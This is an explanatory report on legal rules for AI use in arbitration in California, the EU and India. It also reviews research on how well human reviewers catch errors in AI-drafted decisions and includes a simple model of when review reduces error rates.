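The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. A state may not treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts or obstruct the Act's purpose of enforcing them. In January, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), concluded that the bill "should not run afoul of the FAA" because it only provided guidelines for using AI and did not affect the arbitration of claims. But Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported that the analysis had raised questions about the rules for arbitrators.

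The committee's reasoning is weak. A statute that forbids arbitrators to do something is more than a guideline, and on the strict reading this one affects how parties can arbitrate their claims. If the builder and the owner both chose the AAA's tool, the law would prevent any arbitrator from carrying out their agreement. Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the FAA basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. David Horton told the outlet that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks preemption, unless the Supreme Court rules that federal law itself prohibits automation. He pointed to precedents against state policies that interfere with arbitration's "fundamental attributes".

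The lenient reading, which bans only handing over the decision to AI, carries much less risk because it restates the old rule that arbitrators decide in person and protects what the parties bargained for. States also already regulate arbitrators' ethics. California, for example, requires arbitrators to disclose conflicts of interest. A California court that wanted to uphold the statute would therefore have a reason to read it narrowly.

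The ban is easiest to defend where no human takes part, since Evans and Horton think that the Act doesn't cover rulings by AI alone. The Act probably covers an award that a human reviews and issues, so the law is most open to challenge when applied to the AAA's model.

A challenger could also point out that California restricts arbitrators more than its own judges. An earlier version of SB 574 would have required judges to disclose their use of generative AI. Legislators dropped that requirement and told the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its nonbinding guidance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges. The contrast is awkward for the state but may not decide the case, because the preemption rule on discrimination concerns how a state treats arbitration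 agreements compared with other contracts, not with courts.

The parties' contract may settle the question before a court reaches these issues. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), a dispute over a construction contract, the US Supreme Court let California apply its own arbitration procedure because the parties had agreed to be governed by state law. If the builder's contract adopts California's arbitration rules, the owner can argue that both parties accepted section 1282.1 as a term of the contract.

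## What do European Union rules and India's draft rules require?

SB 574 regulates the arbitrator, while the European Union's 2024 AI Act mostly regulates the companies that supply AI tools and the people who use them at work. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state. A newer EU directive lets either side in a consumer dispute ask for a person to review the outcome. India's Supreme Court has drafted detailed rules on AI in adjudication, but it wrote them for courts.

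### When an arbitration tool counts as high-risk

The AI Act allows uses of AI that it classifies as "high-risk" only under conditions that include testing, technical documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists many of these uses. Point 8(a) covers tools intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts". It also covers tools intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the coverage of alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

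The Act does not define alternative dispute resolution, so lawyers could not be certain that the term included arbitration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, name arbitration in paragraph 426 and add that arbitral awards generally bind the parties much as a court judgment does. In *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter* (2026), Appleton, an arbitration practitioner and legal scholar at New York Law School, urged the Commission to keep that conclusion.

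Under the draft, mediation usually falls outside point 8(a) because it ends in a voluntary agreement. Non-binding recommendations also fall outside it, but a procedure is covered if its ruling binds even one side. If the American Arbitration Association (AAA) offered its AI Arbitrator in the EU, the binding version would almost certainly be high-risk. Its non-binding Resolution Simulator probably would not be, even though the technology behind them is similar.

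A tool is high-risk if it helps with either research or the application of the law, even if it doesn't decide or recommend a result. One of the Commission's examples, a system that drafts decisions in small claims from structured case data and legal templates, is much like the AI Arbitrator. The Commission considers such a system too close to the decision to qualify for any exemption.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either, because under the draft guidelines human involvement cannot alter the purpose for which a company built a tool. A provider therefore cannot make a drafting tool low-risk by requiring an arbitrator to sign the result. Under the lenient reading of SB 574, by contrast, an arbitrator's power to reject the draft may be enough to make the tool lawful.

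### What Article 6(3) exempts

A tool that falls within Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples below apply the Commission's reading of these conditions to the building dispute.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | A tool that would probably qualify |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Files the exhibits in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates |
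| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishes the language of an award that the arbitrator has already written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human's assessment without proper human review | Flags that the damages in the arbitrator's finished award are far from those in similar cases |
| It performs a preparatory task | Lists the legal provisions on late completion without applying them to the case |

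The provider makes this assessment itself. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly. A tool that profiles individuals can never qualify, and a tool that evaluates a specific case or makes a recommendation about it isn't merely preparatory. Providers also can't meet the conditions by splitting a product into parts. If one module summarises the file, another analyses the issues and a third drafts the award, the Commission would assess them together.

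Chronologies are harder to classify. The Commission regards a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the case evidence as outside the high-risk category, because it organises material "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions". But leaving the owner's first emailed complaint out of the timeline in effect treats that email as unimportant. The Commission is more cautious about software that summarises a hearing transcript or selects its key arguments, which it accepts could be high-risk. Selecting events differs little from selecting arguments when a case depends on when somebody complained.

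The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft doesn't address, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. Such a tool could alert the arbitrator to the owner's email. The Act's lightest rules therefore apply when a person writes first and the AI checks the work, the reverse of the AAA's workflow.

These categories do not depend on how often a tool invents things. A tool that only searches a database is usually exempt, though it could still return a false citation, while one that analyses the facts and suggests how precedents apply to them is high-risk. Michel Jeanniot, whose award the Quebec court set aside, says he wrote it himself and then had a legal AI tool add authorities.

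### What Article 14 demands of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act is primarily a design rule. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
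- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds duties for "deployers", the people and organisations that use a system professionally. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work.

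The AAA's design would meet several of these requirements, since its arbitrators can override the draft and are trained to review AI output. Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to notice faults like the one that could make the platform wrongly indicate that a claimant had filed no position statement.

But Article 14 does not expressly require the overseer to read the exhibits, form a view before seeing the draft or spend any minimum time on the case. It requires a system that enables people to remain aware of automation bias, but an arbitrator can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The article contains no test of how many errors reviewers catch. A provider could satisfy it with clear warnings, good training and an easy way to override the output, even if arbitrators seldom overrode it.

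The EU AI Act does not expressly forbid a binding ruling by AI alone. Recital 61 has the strongest wording: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But that sentence is about judges, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties of their own. Article 14 makes a ruling with no human involvement risky, because somebody must be able to override the output. A company could still argue that one supervisor watching hundreds of automated rulings meets that requirement. In the Netherlands or Portugal, the national rule that arbitrators must be natural persons would be a much clearer obstacle.

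The Act does more to preserve evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help parties who, like LaPaglia, try to prove that their arbitrator used AI, but neither article gives the losing party access to them.

Article 86 may help more. It lets a person ask a deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that has legal effects and that, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An owner who lost $40,000 might argue that an unfair hearing harmed their fundamental rights. It is unclear whether companies can use Article 86, and an arbitrator might reply that deliberations are secret.

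A breach of the Act mainly leads to fines for the provider or deployer and does not automatically cancel an award. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the highest fines, for prohibited practices, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. To have an award set aside, a losing party would still have to establish one of the usual grounds, such as a departure from the agreed procedure.

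### Who carries the duties

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that arbitrators who use AI in their work are deployers. Lawyers who use it to prepare a party's case fall outside point 8(a). According to the post, point 8(a) may cover an expert appointed by the tribunal, by analogy with court-appointed experts, but does not cover an expert hired by one party.

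The draft guidelines also list "commercial arbitration institutions" among the bodies whose AI tools are covered. Sixteen institutions objected in the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026), a letter to the Commission dated 23 July. The signatories included the International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration, the London Court of International Arbitration and the AAA's international division.

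The institutions argue that they only administer cases. They receive the request, help appoint the tribunal and manage the costs, while the arbitrators decide who wins. The Commission already excludes the offices that run the courts from the term "judicial authority", and the institutions have asked for the same treatment. They want the high-risk classification to depend on whether an AI tool is used "by, or on behalf of, the arbitral tribunal" in deciding the case.

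The correction makes sense for an institution that uses AI to schedule hearings. It matters less for the AAA, which also built the tool that analyses the issues and drafts the award. If the AAA offered that tool in the EU, it would be the provider and have its own duties on testing, documentation and design, even if the Commission accepted everything in the letter. Since the tool would be used for the tribunal's work, it would be high-risk under the letter's own test.

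In the letter, the institutions also argue that the New York Convention's reference to awards by "permanent arbitral bodies" makes awards from institutional cases enforceable but does not mean that the institution decides them. If they are right, a company selling rulings by AI alone is less likely to count as a permanent arbitral body.

An arbitrator who privately consults a general chatbot is harder to classify. The Commission looks at the purpose the provider intended for a tool, and the maker of a general chatbot will rarely intend it for arbitration. But under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. It is unsettled whether asking a chatbot who should win one case counts as such a change. If it does, the arbitrator takes on documentation and testing duties that no individual could realistically perform;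 otherwise, the arbitrator escapes the high-risk rules. Kluwer Arbitration Blog sensibly advises arbitrators to look at what their tools do, not how companies market them, although the provider's stated purpose matters most legally.

The Act's geographical reach is also uncertain. It covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if the AI system's output "is used in the Union". Suppose an arbitrator in New York signs an AI draft and the builder enforces the award against the owner's bank account in Germany. The output has arguably been used in the EU, but the draft guidelines do not settle whether that is enough for the Act to apply, or whether the seat of the arbitration or the arbitrator's home matters more.

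### When the high-risk rules begin

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems appeared that month and the rest were still in development.

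Many tools may remain exempt after the high-risk rules take effect. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a system already on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that launches an award-drafting tool in November 2027 could avoid them until it makes such a change. The regulation sets a fixed deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use, but that deadline does not cover private arbitration. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, though providers would have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

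Article 4 already applies. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it, but the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support staff in developing that knowledge. This falls well short of requiring an arbitrator to be competent to check an AI draft.

The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February for publishing the final guidelines and does not appear to have adopted them by early December 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published on 12 November, still refers to a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to finish by the end of the year, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, found no formal timetable.

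The final guidelines won't be binding either. The general principles volume of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The final version will probably still include arbitration, since even the institutions that wrote to the Commission did not dispute its inclusion.

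### Consumer disputes and review on request

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) amends the 2013 directive on settling consumer disputes out of court. It covers disputes between businesses and consumers who live in the EU, when they are handled by "ADR entities", which are dispute resolution bodies that national authorities have approved and listed. Some of these bodies propose a solution and others impose one. The directive does not cover private arbitration providers that are not on a national list, or disputes between companies.

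The new rule is in Article 5(2)(d) of the amended 2013 directive. An ADR entity that uses "automated means" in its decision-making process must inform the parties in advance, "in a clear, comprehensible and easily accessible way". If a party asks, the entity must also have the outcome "reviewed by a natural person from the ADR entity". Point (e) requires the entity to tell the parties about this right.

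Recital 21 gives the reason, which is that automated tools "can carry certain risks of bias and opacity". It includes in the decision-making process actions that influence whether the entity takes a case and how it decides the case, but not "purely administrative or technical tasks". Using AI to draft the decision clearly counts as part of that process. Using it to prepare a chronology probably does too if the chronology influences the outcome, which makes the directive broader on this point than the Commission's reading of the AI Act. The directive also covers simple automated tools that may not count as AI.

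The reviewer must meet the standards of Article 6(1), which include independence, impartiality, a general understanding of law, and knowledge of how to resolve consumer disputes. ADR entities must provide the necessary training.

The directive does not set a deadline for requesting a review or state whether the outcome binds anyone in the meantime. It does not expressly require the reviewer to start afresh, or to be someone other than the person who approved the AI draft, although the duty of impartiality is an argument for choosing someone else. Member states will have to fill these gaps in their national laws, which they must adopt by 20 March 2028 and apply from 20 September 2028.

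In the building dispute, an EU homeowner who complains to a listed body that the work was late could use the right to a review. The builder's claim for the unpaid invoice would probably not qualify, because the 2013 directive excludes procedures that a business starts against a consumer.

### Review in every case or only on request

The two EU models put the human at different points in the process.

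| | AI Act, high-risk rules | Directive (EU) 2025/2647 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes covered | Arbitration and other ADR with legal effects, including between companies | Consumer disputes before listed ADR entities |
| When a person must act | A person must be able to oversee the system whenever it is in use | A person must review the outcome if a party asks |
| Who that person is | Someone with competence, training, authority and support | Someone from the ADR entity with legal knowledge, independence and impartiality |
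| Advance notice to the parties | Deployers must inform individuals if the system helps to make decisions about them | The entity must inform both parties |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 20 September 2028 |

Review on request takes less time, because reviewers look only at disputed outcomes. It may also be more focused, because an owner who asks for a review can point to an email left out of the decision. That gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the AI's account from the start, whereas an arbitrator who checks every draft usually starts with only the draft.

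The weakness is that somebody has to ask for a review. The owner will notice that an email is missing but may not realise that the decision misstates the law on late completion. A consumer without a lawyer may assume that the decision must be right, or that a review would be a formality. Businesses with many cases will learn when a request is worth making, so the right could help them more than the consumers it is mainly meant to protect.

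Oversight in every case protects people who don't complain, but only if the overseer actually reviews the awards. The AI Act's test is whether a person can intervene, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined a particular award. An ADR entity that receives a request under the directive must have a person review that outcome. The directive is stricter in this respect, though it applies to fewer cases.

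Review on request also suits some disputes better than others. Under the 2013 directive, a consumer who agrees to use an ADR body before a dispute arises keeps the right to go to court, and the body can impose a binding solution only on parties who were told it would be binding and specifically accepted this. An American employee with an arbitration clause has no such protection. Commercial arbitration also has no stage for such a review, because the arbitrator normally cannot reconsider a signed award. An institution that wanted to offer review on request would have to delay the award's binding effect until the deadline for requests had passed.

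The European Commission notes that the directive's safeguards apply alongside the AI Act, so a listed body that issues binding decisions with a high-risk tool will eventually have to comply with both. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation provides a separate right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions.

### India's draft regulations

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published its Draft Regulations for the Use of AI in Courts, with 57 regulations in ten chapters. In *Beyond the Courtroom*, on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma of the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas call them the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI in adjudication. The draft requires AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and places accountability "exclusively" on the human who decides.

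The draft applies to courts, so it would govern a judge who hears a challenge to an award but not the arbitrator who wrote it. Singh and Sharma, writing in mid-September, still treated the regulations as a draft and advised against adopting them wholesale in arbitration. A single set of duties can cover a judge and a court registry because both belong to one public institution, whereas the tribunal, the institution and the parties' lawyers in an arbitration use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. The institutions' letter to the European Commission makes a similar point.

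The draft also contains very little about lawyers and parties, apart from a rule that anyone who submits AI output to a court as independent evidence must disclose where it came from. Singh and Sharma consider this gap more serious in arbitration, because confidential proceedings can hide mistakes that a public court would expose. They give the example of an Abu Dhabi court that ordered a law firm to pay AED 282,508 in December 2025 after the firm cited authorities generated by AI.

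The two lawyers suggest a narrow range of acceptable uses for arbitrators, such as drafting a procedural timetable or a chronology of undisputed facts. Limiting the chronology to undisputed facts is more cautious than the European Commission's example, which would leave a tool outside the high-risk rules even if it built a timeline of contested events. In the building dispute, an AI tool could list the dates of the contract and the invoice, but the arbitrator would have to work out from the exhibits when the owner first complained.

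Indian law already provides some guidance outside the draft rules. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court criticised the National Company Law Tribunal and its appeal body for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent". The Court held that adjudicators may use AI only "in aid of adjudication", with humans keeping full control. Both bodies are public tribunals, so the judgment does not directly bind private arbitrators, but a party challenging an award that rests on invented cases could still cite the judgment.

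## How well do human reviewers catch errors in AI drafts?

The European, Californian and Indian rules all depend on a person noticing when an AI tool is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested how often arbitrators do. The closest evidence comes from studies of law students checking court files and doctors checking AI advice. In one study, law students caught most of an AI tool's mistakes, while in another, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

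One large experiment covered arbitration, but it tested only whether human review makes a decision seem fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. A process can seem fair and still let errors through, so the results don't show how well reviewers catch them.

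### Law students checking debt claims

The most relevant experiment concerns default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued does not respond. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff have to find the faults in a claim without an opponent's help. An arbitrator is in much the same position when one side files nothing. The court's staff spend about four minutes on a file that averages 55 pages.

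Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases where the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have defeated the claim, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. They then built an AI tool that checks a claim against seven legal requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, and quotes the supporting passages from the file.

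The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Accuracy on the average requirement was about 88% without the tool and 94% with it, and students with the tool took 25.9% less time.

For human review, the more relevant comparison is between the students who had the tool and the tool alone. The students scored one to three percentage points higher than the tool on six of the seven requirements. On the seventh, whether the creditor was asking for more than the original complaint had claimed, the tool scored 93% and the students 91%. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, but they also accepted some on points that unaided students had got right. Worledge and colleagues did not show that the students' advantage over the tool was statistically significant. The evidence that the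 tool improved the students' accuracy is therefore good, but the evidence that their review improved on the tool's own results is much weaker.

The task was also easier than reviewing most awards. Each requirement has a fairly definite answer, the tool quoted its sources, and the students had more than twice as long as court staff do. By contrast, whether the owner in the building dispute complained in time is more a matter of judgment. But the students were new to the work, and an experienced arbitrator might catch more. The experiment also lasted only four hours. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, partly because people may rely on the tool too much or too little as they get used to it.

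A much larger trial involved judges but didn't count the errors they caught. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to one of three groups. One had an AI assistant and training in how to use it, one had the assistant and only general training, and one had no assistant. Districts with a median share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. A falling appeal rate is some reassurance about the quality of court decisions, but this measure isn't available in arbitration, which normally has no appeals.

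### Doctors and planted errors

To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, researchers have to know where the errors are, so they often plant them. Doctors were the subjects in many of these experiments.

In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unchanged recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians did not have to consult the recommendations. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measures the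 harm done by bad advice, not whether doctors do better without AI. A good tool would also be wrong much less often than in half of all cases.

Reviewing a finished draft is closer to an arbitrator's task. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and most of the doctors did not revise those drafts to fix the errors.

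An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
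|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Other studies are more encouraging. Human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. One likely reason is that clinicians can compare the note with their memory of the consultation. An arbitrator who decides on documents alone can only compare the draft with the file.

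*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that did recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. Experiments on the general public may therefore exaggerate how easily AI would mislead an arbitrator. But the Pakistani physicians and the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong suggestions still made them considerably less accurate.

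### Invented content and missing content

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a material fact that the draft leaves out. A reviewer can look up a cited case, but omissions are harder to see because nothing in the draft points to what is missing. The paper therefore concludes that a reviewer can find them only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to do.

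Even visible errors get past human reviewers. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing every year. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out errors the judges had missed: made-up quotes, misstated outcomes and allegations that nobody had made.

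*From Process to Evidence* probably goes too far on omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Doctors can notice that a reply lacks a standard warning because they already know it belongs there. Likewise, an arbitrator who knows construction law could notice that a draft ignores a leading case. But the arbitrator could not know from expertise that the owner sent an email on a particular day, and would have to find it in the exhibits.

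Using a second AI tool to check the first may not fill this gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI reviewers on clinical notes and found them much weaker at noticing what was missing. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make them reliable. AI does better at checking citations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but its overall score was only 55%, which implies that more than half of the problems it flagged were false alarms. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models probably do better.

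### How accurate is AI on its own?

The value of review also depends on how often the draft is wrong. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), a well-known early test, gave GPT-4o the same simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not, while the human judges were somewhat swayed by the defendant's character.

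In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, a question with complicated rules. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the human judges answered inconsistently and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges.

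More recent tests are harder. On *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published in October, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 84.4% correct and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 78.5%. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 32% and 58%. On the benchmark's main measure, Claude Sonnet 5 erred by applying a rule too rigidly three times as often as by using discretion without good grounds, which fits Posner's findings. Neither of the two best performers is among the strongest models available now, so these scores probably understate what AI can do.

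An arbitrator's draft also has to get the facts right when a party misstates the record. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job* (2026) had eight AI models act as judges and planted an error in the material from one side's lawyer. The models adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, and three of the weaker models accounted for most of those. This is a good result, though some models may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record. But under ordinary instructions the models named and corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, so a human reading the others would not learn that a lawyer had got the facts wrong.

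Predicting a court's decisions is a different skill. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. It found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual performance measures overstated how good they were.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that AI models' answers to a set of difficult legal questions tended to fall within the range of human answers but clustered tightly, while people disagreed widely. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found the same pattern in how people and models filled gaps in contracts. This consistency is an advantage for two builders with identical invoices, who should get the same ruling. But it also makes a second model a weak check on the first, because the two are likely to agree even when both are wrong.

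Wide disagreement among people also makes errors harder to measure. Some drafts are plainly wrong because they cite an invented case or misread a date. Others reach a result that half of all competent arbitrators would reject, and a reviewer who changes that result hasn't necessarily corrected or caused an error. Counts of the errors that reviewers correct and cause therefore apply most clearly to the first kind.

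### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 awards and 50 of them are wrong. A human arbitrator reviews them all, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly introduces errors into 2% of the sound ones. The review corrects 20 awards and leaves 30 wrong, but it also makes 19 of the 950 sound awards wrong. The total falls from 50 wrong awards to 49.

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for arbitrators. To find out in general when review helps, let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of awards that are wrong is:

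*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The left side is the errors removed and the right side is the errors added. Dividing both sides by *ef* gives *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. The reviewer's rate of good corrections, divided by their rate of bad changes, has to exceed the number of sound drafts for every wrong one. In the example, there are 19 sound drafts for every wrong one and the reviewer's ratio is 40 to 2, or 20, which is only just enough.

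The table keeps the rate of bad changes at 2% and varies the other two.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Share the reviewer corrects | Old errors left | New errors added | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 50 | 20% | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Even a mediocre reviewer is valuable when drafts are often wrong. As the tool improves, the same reviewer helps less and eventually does harm. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a reviewer who corrects all 10 but introduces errors into 2% of the others leaves about 20 wrong. So a better AI tool needs a more careful reviewer, especially one who seldom changes a draft without good reason.

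A reviewer who approves every draft unchanged leaves the tool's error rate as it was. This can be better than a hasty review, which may introduce more errors than it corrects, but it is worse than a good review.

False alarms were a practical problem in the study of default judgments. Among 204 reviews, 11 involved a defect that should have defeated the claim. Students without the tool caught eight of the 11 but rejected 18% of the sound claims, making nearly 40 mistakes. Students with the tool caught nine and rejected 9% of the sound claims, making about 20 mistakes. Approving every claim unread would have produced only 11. The students were reviewing creditors' claims, not AI drafts, but review of AI drafts also reduces mistakes only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

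The court still shouldn't necessarily approve everything, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Approving a defective claim can lead to deductions from the wages of someone who doesn't owe the money, while wrongly rejecting a claim makes a debt buyer lose it. When the harms differ, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the harm from the corresponding mistake. In the building dispute the harms are equal, since either the owner or the builder would wrongly lose $40,000.

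People can also add errors by failing to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 American physicians access to a chatbot. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access must therefore have overruled or never obtained many of the better answers.

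### Why reviewers approve drafts they should reject

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. Experiments have found it in jurors and professional judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. Thomson Reuters reports a study in which anchoring and other biases influenced 167 federal magistrate judges in ways that could produce errors. Those experiments did not involve AI drafts, but a draft award gives an arbitrator a strong anchor because it contains a figure and an argument for it.

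A draft can also anchor the arbitrator to the question it addresses first. In a construction dispute, if the draft opens with whether the owner complained too late, the arbitrator may check that point carefully, agree with the answer, and never consider whether the builder finished late or how much the delay cost the owner.

Time pressure limits how much of the file a reviewer can check. The Los Angeles court's staff had four minutes per case. In an audit of 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, the court had refused none for failing the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have led to refusal. The law students had more time and caught most such defects, but they also had an explicit checklist, so time may not fully explain the difference.

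*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of effort directly, though with an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts based on companies' financial statements and could look up one line of a statement at a time. It caught none of the 25 defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A person might choose better lines to check, but no reviewer can compare a draft with records they haven't opened.

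The same test measured the effect of trust. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%. The radiologists, by contrast, had learned to trust their tool from ten correct suggestions in a row.

It is reasonable to check a reliable tool less often, but the reviewer may not notice if its reliability changes. An arbitrator who has approved dozens of sound drafts in construction cases will probably also trust the tool to draft awards in commercial cases, even if it is less reliable there.

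Pay per case has a similar effect, because each extra hour of review lowers the arbitrator's hourly rate. No study seems to have measured how this affects arbitrators, but in experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants rejected more wrong AI answers when they were paid for performance and told after each answer whether it was right. The share they rejected rose from 20% to only 42%, according to a Lawyers Weekly article by a company that sells legal software. Arbitrators seldom receive such feedback.

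If an arbitrator corrected only 20% of the wrong drafts, the first example would have 59 errors, more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

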